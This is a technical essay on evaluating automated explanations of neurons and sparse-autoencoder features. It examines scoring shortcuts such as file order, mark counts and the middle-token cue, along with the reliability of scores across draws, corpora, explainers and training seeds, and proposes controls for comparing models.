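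The test covered 200 features from each SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote each explanation from up to 15 strongly activating texts, then used it to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that didn't. For one type of SAE, the average classification score was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. The soft-frozen version also did about as well at changing facts in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in (0.73 compared with 0.72).

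Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A detection test asks when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. The decoder had some freedom as well. A unit vector d with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction u can be written as

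d = 0.8u + 0.6v

where v is any direction at right angles to u. The vector can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training finds useful. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Fixing the encoder comes closer to removing what the test measures, because each feature's pattern of activity then depends on a random direction. Scores fell in that version, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot of apparently readable features for random directions, perhaps because similar texts have similar activations in a trained model, so a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a group of related texts.

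### Predicting activations from the order of the texts

The other control keeps the model unchanged and removes the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested how well simple rules could score on public evaluation data without using the explanation or even the text. If such a rule scores well, the test's design gives away some of the answers.

One test applied a rule that ignores the explanation to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues released. Each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts come first in the data. The rule predicts 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every token in the rest.

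| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's simulation from the explanation | 0.160 |
| 1 for the first five excerpts, 0 for the others | 0.227 |
| Each excerpt's true average activation | 0.288 |

The file-order rule beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. To see why, suppose that each group contains half the tokens. If μ₁ is the neuron's average activation in the strong excerpts, μ₀ its average in the others, and σ the standard deviation over all tokens, the rule's score is

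r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / 2σ

A score of 0.227 requires the two averages to differ by only about 0.45 standard deviations, and top-and-random scoring creates such a difference by design.

The third prediction needs the real activations, so it isn't a usable rule. Its score is the ceiling described earlier for any prediction that gives every token in an excerpt the same value.

GPT-4 simulated the excerpts without access to their order in the file, so its score of 0.160 came from the explanations and the text. But even a score of 0.25 on this kind of test doesn't by itself show that an explanation identifies the right tokens.

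This matters for comparing models because the file-order rule's score depends on the neurons. If a new activation function makes a neuron's strong excerpts stand out more from random text, the rule will score higher for that model. A simulator that recognises only the general topic of the strong excerpts could also score higher. Scoring only on random excerpts removes this particular shortcut.

### Counting marks and finding the middle token

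Fuzzing has a different shortcut. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. The runs cover 500 random features from one SAE on GPT-2 small, each with 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones.

In an activating example, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest activation. A non-activating example has no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens per activating example, rounded up. This average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold.

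Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens of each activating example and 0 elsewhere. Only the token with activation 10 reaches the threshold of 3, so these examples get one mark each. But the average count of active tokens is three, so every non-activating example gets three marks. Someone who knew this could get every answer right by counting marks. In the real runs, activating examples had an average of 1.9 marks and non-activating ones 3.6.

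The counting rule requires the number of marks the software gave the non-activating examples. With that number, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. A second rule, which does not use that number, answered yes whenever an example had fewer marks than the most-marked example in the run, and it reached 0.905. Because this rule came from looking at the data, the paper tested it again on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

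Neuronpedia's examples for this SAE also reveal where a feature is most active. They are usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating examples. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732. Jev, which was given the explanations, averaged 0.478 on a set of 49 features whose examples had the same flaw.

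The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software has another shortcut. It always marks the 25th token in a 32-token non-activating example, but marks that token in only 4.3% of activating examples. A rule that checks only whether this token is marked is right 97.8% of the time.

### Whether the shortcuts affect published results

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested whether language models use the shortcut by giving each non-activating example the marks of an activating one. This removed the shortcut, and the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by only 0.001 with the new ones. Gemma 3 27B's score rose by 0.028.

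Some evidence suggests that scorers respond to a mark on the middle token. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating example when that token was unmarked. However, examples with an unmarked middle token may be harder, and for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was under four points and could be due to chance.

A model trained on such examples is more likely to learn the shortcut. The paper trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's short examples to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, the encoder scored 0.526 when trained and tested with explanations and 0.438 when trained and tested without them, so most of its performance didn't depend on the explanations. Anyone who fine-tunes a simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, should check how well it scores without explanations.

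To remove the position cue, the paper used new 64-token windows of ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random place in each. On these windows, predicting activity on the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev averaged 0.331 with each feature's own explanation and 0.013 with explanations of other features. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model than those used for the fuzzing runs, averaged 0.194 and 0.019. Simulators can therefore get a substantial score from the explanation when the position of the strongest activation is random.

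New windows can give misleading activations if the text lacks the special token the model needs at the start. The median per-feature correlation between the paper's activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.978 with this token and 0.082 without it. When the special token was missing, the first ordinary token had a residual vector about 29 times as long as the others, and most of the SAE's activity fell on that first token.

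The paper doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's examples and on the new windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores on Neuronpedia's examples also had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those of the middle-token rule, so the shortcut may have had some influence. Planting such a cue in the new windows raised scores but hardly changed the ranking, so it is unclear whether this test could detect a cue that did reorder features.

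The paper also rescored two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B whose published fuzzing scores differ by 0.03, with the larger SAE ahead. Removing the shortcut changed the gap by only 0.004, which is reasonable evidence that the shortcut didn't create it. But even with the shortcut, the local scorer didn't reproduce the published gap. It scored the larger SAE 0.025 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, so the test provides no evidence that the published order is right.

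### Controls for a comparison of two models

A researcher who compares two models can run all of these controls on both. The numbers in this invented example are correlations from top-and-random scoring:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, real explanations | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Trained model, shuffled explanations | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Best rule that ignores the explanation | 0.33 | 0.20 |
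| Untrained copy, real explanations | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Model A leads by 0.08, but each control gives a reason to doubt that lead. Shuffled explanations score much higher for model A, and real explanations beat them by nearly the same amount in both models, 0.21 and 0.20. The untrained copies also differ by 0.08, so the architecture alone might account for the gap. A rule that ignores the explanation could also score higher than model A does.

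Shuffling the explanations, so that each neuron gets one written for another neuron, also tests whether the simulator can do its job. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev averaged 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Two small open models tested in the same way scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the real explanations, within chance variation of their scores with shuffled ones. Using either of these two simulators to compare subject models would be meaningless.

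If many neurons in a model respond to the same common words, one neuron's explanation will partly fit another, which can raise the shuffled score well above zero. Subtracting that score would then remove some information about the neurons, though a high shuffled score would still show that the explanations contain little that is specific to any one neuron. Scoring with a blank explanation as well would help to distinguish this overlap from what the simulator predicts for neurons in general, since a blank explanation leaves only those predictions.

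The rules that ignore the explanation should match how the test was built. For top-and-random scoring, one rule should predict 1 throughout the strong excerpts. For fuzzing, other rules should count the marks and check fixed positions. Researchers should choose the rules in advance, because the best of many will look good partly by luck. Rerunning the scoring with different settings can't replace these rules, because a cue that is present under every setting doesn't make the scores vary.

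*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. This standard is hard to meet with top-and-random scoring. GPT-4's average score on the 400 neurons fails it, even though GPT-4 did use the explanations. For comparing models, it would be enough to report the rule's score for each model and check whether the ranking stays the same on text without the cue the rule uses.

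### How far the results apply to neurons

Most of these controls used SAE features, except for the work on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, which directly shows both the file-order shortcut and the effect of shuffled explanations on the kind of score that OpenAI introduced. The fuzzing results come mainly from one SAE, but the fuzzing shortcut could be stronger for neurons. A GELU neuron can be slightly above zero on dozens of tokens in a text while only one or two reach the 30% threshold. If the software counted all of those tokens as active, non-activating examples would have far more marks than activating ones.

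The results on random models are harder to apply to neurons. An SAE trained on a random model can learn directions that match single tokens, but the random model's own neurons are untrained. Each computes a random weighted sum of its inputs, so it should respond to many unrelated tokens and be difficult to describe. Random neurons would probably score much lower than the SAE features in Heap and colleagues' experiment, so the gap between trained and random models should be larger for neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' features with fixed random encoders scored poorly, which fits this expectation because those features are the closest thing in either study to random neurons.

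A sparse architecture could be different. In the main model of *Sparse Transformer*, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active at each token. Suppose an untrained copy had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and context did not affect its neurons. On average, each neuron would then be active on about 49 tokens that had nothing in common. But if one of them was a common word and the others were rare, the neuron would look like a clean detector for that word, and an explanation that named only the word could score well.

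## How much the score varies when the procedure is repeated

Scoring the same units twice can give quite different results, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They tested SAE features rather than neurons, taken from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. In their basic procedure, Gemini Flash, a small Google model, explains a feature from the ten 32-token texts that activate it most, then scores the explanation on other texts.

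They changed one part of this procedure at a time, using roughly 250 features per model in most experiments. The corpus was the Pile (a mixed collection also used to train the SAEs), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub. To vary the texts, they drew five random sets of ten from each feature's top 100. The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, and the wording was either the original explanation or one of three paraphrases. For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures with everything else fixed.

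### Reliability and shares of variance

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well features keep their scores when a setting changes. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance:

ICC = V_features / (V_features + V_unwanted)

V_features is the variance from lasting differences between features, and V_unwanted is all other variance. The ICC is 1 if one feature always scores 0.2 and another always scores 0.8, and it is 0 if the scores are reassigned to features at random in each new setting. When the ICC is below 0.5, V_unwanted is larger than V_features.

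A variance decomposition goes a step further and divides the variation among its sources. These are the results for simulation scores on Pythia:

| What changed | Settings | ICC | Share of variance | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 5 | −0.021 | 50% | −0.124 to 0.522 |
| Corpus | 4 | 0.028 | 38% | 0.567 to 0.705 |
| Explainer | 2 | 0.568 | 5% | 0.740 to 0.753 |
| Wording | 4 | 0.860 | 4% | 0.634 to 0.670 |
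| SAE architecture | 3 | Not applicable | 2% | 0.602 to 0.756 |

The shares come from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 59% for the draw and under 7% for architecture. Either way, van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices about the procedure affect the score more than architecture does, and they find the same for their other three measures and for Apertus.

A feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text, which can lower the ICC across corpora even if the score is sound. For one Pythia feature, the Pile produced an explanation about bacteria and GitHub code produced one about computer viruses, and both scored well (0.87 and 0.79). But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so differences in the kind of text can't fully account for the low ICC.

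Changing the architecture moved the average score by 0.154 (last column of the table), slightly more than changing the corpus did, yet architecture accounts for 2% of the variance and the corpus for 38%. Features in different SAEs don't correspond to one another, so architecture's share includes only changes in the average score, while the other four shares also include every change in an individual feature's score. Calculating the shares this way from the published ICCs and standard deviations gives about 46%, 41%, 5%, 5% and 2%, close to those in the table.

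The small share attributed to architecture is therefore a poor guide for comparing model-level scores. On Pythia, the standard SAE averaged 0.756 and the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, averaged 0.602. With 250 features each, that gap would be about five standard errors.

The architecture results have a different weakness: they don't repeat well. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE came first with 0.675, and BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, came last with 0.508. But four of the experiments included the same BatchTopK setup, with the Pile, Gemini Flash and the original wording, and its average on Apertus ranged from 0.492 to 0.672. Those two averages differ by nearly six standard errors, so the choice of features alone can't plausibly explain the gap. With the higher figure, BatchTopK would tie with Matryoshka.

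### Why the draw mattered so much

Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICC for draws as meaning that features' rankings agreed less than chance. A ratio of variances can't really be negative, though, and Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value simply a bad estimate. They also show that this version of the ICC is misleading when a setting shifts all the scores together. If V_c is the variance of such shifts, V_n is the remaining noise and k is the number of settings, the formula estimates

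(V_features − V_c/k) / (V_features + V_c + V_n − V_c/k)

A large enough shared shift makes this negative. The shifts between draws were very large, as the average simulation scores show:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

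The two models' averages rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.995, even though the models have different features with different top texts. Something other than the features must be moving the averages. One possibility is that a shared random seed puts texts of the same rank in the same place in every prompt. If the scorer tended to give higher numbers to earlier texts, the order would raise every feature's score in one draw and lower every feature's score in another.

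Removing the shared shifts raises the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, so the ranking of individual features is still barely consistent. The top ten Pythia features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as random picks would. After paraphrasing, the overlap was 28 times the chance level.

Changes in the explanations don't account for the variation in scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ran from −0.177 to 0.729. Comparing explanations is therefore no substitute for repeating the scoring. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes resampling the texts many times, explaining the neuron again each time, and counting how often each concept comes up. The algebra feature would have looked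 very stable under this check, even though its scores varied widely.

The draw experiment's five averages on Pythia have a mean of 0.19, while no average in the other experiments is below 0.567. Choosing from the top 100 texts instead of always using the top ten seems to have made the task much harder, so the share of variance attributed to draws may not apply to the basic procedure.

### One prediction per token or per text

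These simulation scores may not be the same kind as OpenAI's. Van der Ben and colleagues say in both the main text and the appendix that their scorer predicts an activation for every token. But in the prompt printed in the appendix, the scorer is given several whole texts and told to return one number for each.

If they used that prompt as printed, each score is a correlation over perhaps 10 or 20 numbers instead of several hundred. When the true correlation is zero, the standard error of a correlation over n independent pairs is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for 10 texts, 0.23 for 20, and 0.06 for the 320 tokens in ten 32-token texts. Within each draw, the features' scores on Pythia had a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.35, which is consistent with one prediction per text. This doesn't prove that there was one prediction per text, because features also differ from one another, and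 a few very large activations can make a token-level correlation noisy too.

The uncertainty limits what we can conclude from the study about scores based on 640 tokens. Those scores might be much more repeatable for a single neuron, although changing the corpus could still affect them.

Detection scores, which don't have this ambiguity, were steadier. Their average on Pythia ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws and from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora. Scores for individual features were still unreliable, with an ICC of 0.178 across draws and 0.151 across corpora. The test used ten active and ten inactive texts with a yes-or-no answer for each, so a feature's score could change only in steps of 0.05. Most features were within one or two steps of the average. Although detection scores varied less, the differences between the three architectures were also smaller (0.657 to 0.678).

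### What averaging removes

Noise in individual neurons matters much less for a model-level score, because independent errors partly cancel in an average. If scores have a standard deviation of σ within each model, and a researcher scores N neurons from each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ · √(2/N)

With σ = 0.25 and N = 250, this is about 0.022. The assumed σ is realistic, since the simulation scores on Pythia had standard deviations from 0.17 to 0.44.

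The self-ablated model of Ferrao and colleagues scored 0.05 higher than its baseline. With 250 neurons per model, that lead would be a little over two standard errors. They scored every neuron, so the standard error due to noise in individual neurons should be smaller. With 4,000 neurons per model, for example, it would be 0.006. This noise is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

Averages are less sensitive to this variation than other summaries. Suppose that every neuron in a model has a true score of 0.5 and that each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average would still be about 0.5, but roughly 12% of neurons would appear to score above 0.8. A noisier procedure could therefore make more neurons in the same model appear well explained.

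### What matched settings cancel

Scoring more neurons does not correct for an effect that shifts all their scores. On Pythia, moving from the Pile to GitHub code lowered the average score by 0.138, nearly three times the self-ablation gap. If one study had scored the baseline on the Pile and another had scored the modified model on GitHub code, comparing their results would not have shown the effect of the modification.

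Using the same settings for both models removes the problem if they respond in the same way. Let e_A and e_B be the effects of the chosen settings on the averages of models A and B:

observed gap = true gap + (e_A − e_B) + noise

If a change of corpus lowers both averages by 0.14, the gap between them stays the same, but if it lowers one by 0.14 and the other by 0.09, the gap changes by 0.05, which is as large as the self-ablation result.

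The draws, the largest source of variance here, show this cancellation unusually clearly. They moved each model's average by about 0.6, but the difference between Pythia and Apertus on the same draw stayed between −0.004 and 0.068, and much of that remaining variation could come from noise in the features. Comparing Pythia's third draw with Apertus's fifth would have given a gap of 0.65, mostly because the draws differed.

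Changing the explainer had a less uniform effect. Replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini raised the average by 0.013 on Pythia and by 0.037 on Apertus. The 0.024 difference could be due to chance, but it is about half the self-ablation gap. Scores for two small models trained on the same stories should change more similarly than scores for Pythia and Apertus. Still, a training method that changes how often neurons are active could also change how much their scores depend on the texts. Ferrao and colleagues report results for only one set of scoring conditions.

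Even a gap that survives every change of setting could still come from a cue that is present in all of them.

### The stability check and reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers check the stability of scores before interpreting differences between them. Researchers would repeat the evaluation several times while varying one factor, preferably the draw, because repeating it takes few resources. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and the highest-scoring features overlap between runs at least twice as much as expected by chance.

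This is a sensible test for picking out individual features, but it can mislead when comparing two averages. The draws on Pythia and Apertus fail it badly, even though the difference between the models was fairly stable. The ICC also depends on how much the neurons differ from one another. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.96 for a model whose neurons' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.26 for a model whose neurons are all about equally readable, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A training method that made every neuron easy to explain could therefore fail the check because the neurons' scores would be so similar.

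For a comparison of models, it would be better to score both under each of several settings and report how much the gap changes. The same thinking affects how one would use the five items on the reporting checklist:

| Item | What the checklist requires | For neurons in two separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and domain | Use identical texts, and try a second corpus |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researcher chose them | Especially important if the models differ in activation density |
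| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | Match the draws between models and average over several |
| Explainer | Name and version | Use the same one, and repeat with another |
| Stability | The ICC, the overlap of top features, or both | Report the variation in the gap as well |

Sampling matters partly because it determines which units get a score. Of the Pythia features in the corpus experiment, 258 had at least one activating text in the Pile and 215 had one in Wikipedia. Requiring ten such texts reduced these numbers to 143 and 131. The same rule could exclude many more neurons from a sparse model than from a dense one, even if both models were given the same texts.

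The scorer is missing from the checklist, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that it can affect scores and that they didn't vary it. It should be included, because changing only the simulator shifted Transluce's average score for Llama by more than 0.2.

### Differences between training seeds

The checklist also leaves out the training seed, because the study compared settings on models that were already trained. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar problem for SAEs, whose reconstruction error can appear to have settled while the directions they learn still differ between seeds. For neurons, the relevant seed is the one used to train the subject model. The neurons of two retrained models have no natural pairing, so researchers would have to compare designs by their averages over several models.

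With m models per design and N neurons from each, the standard error of the difference between two designs is

√[ 2 · (σ_seed²/m + σ²/(mN)) ]

Suppose σ_seed, the standard deviation of the true model-level score between seeds, is 0.03 and σ is 0.25, as in the earlier examples. With one model per design and 250 neurons per model, the standard error of the difference between two designs is 0.048. Raising the number of neurons to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.044. Five models per design with 50 neurons each also require 250 explanations per design, but lower the standard error to 0.029. Even then, a gap of 0.05 would be less than two standard errors. With 250 neurons from each of the five models, the standard error would be 0.021.
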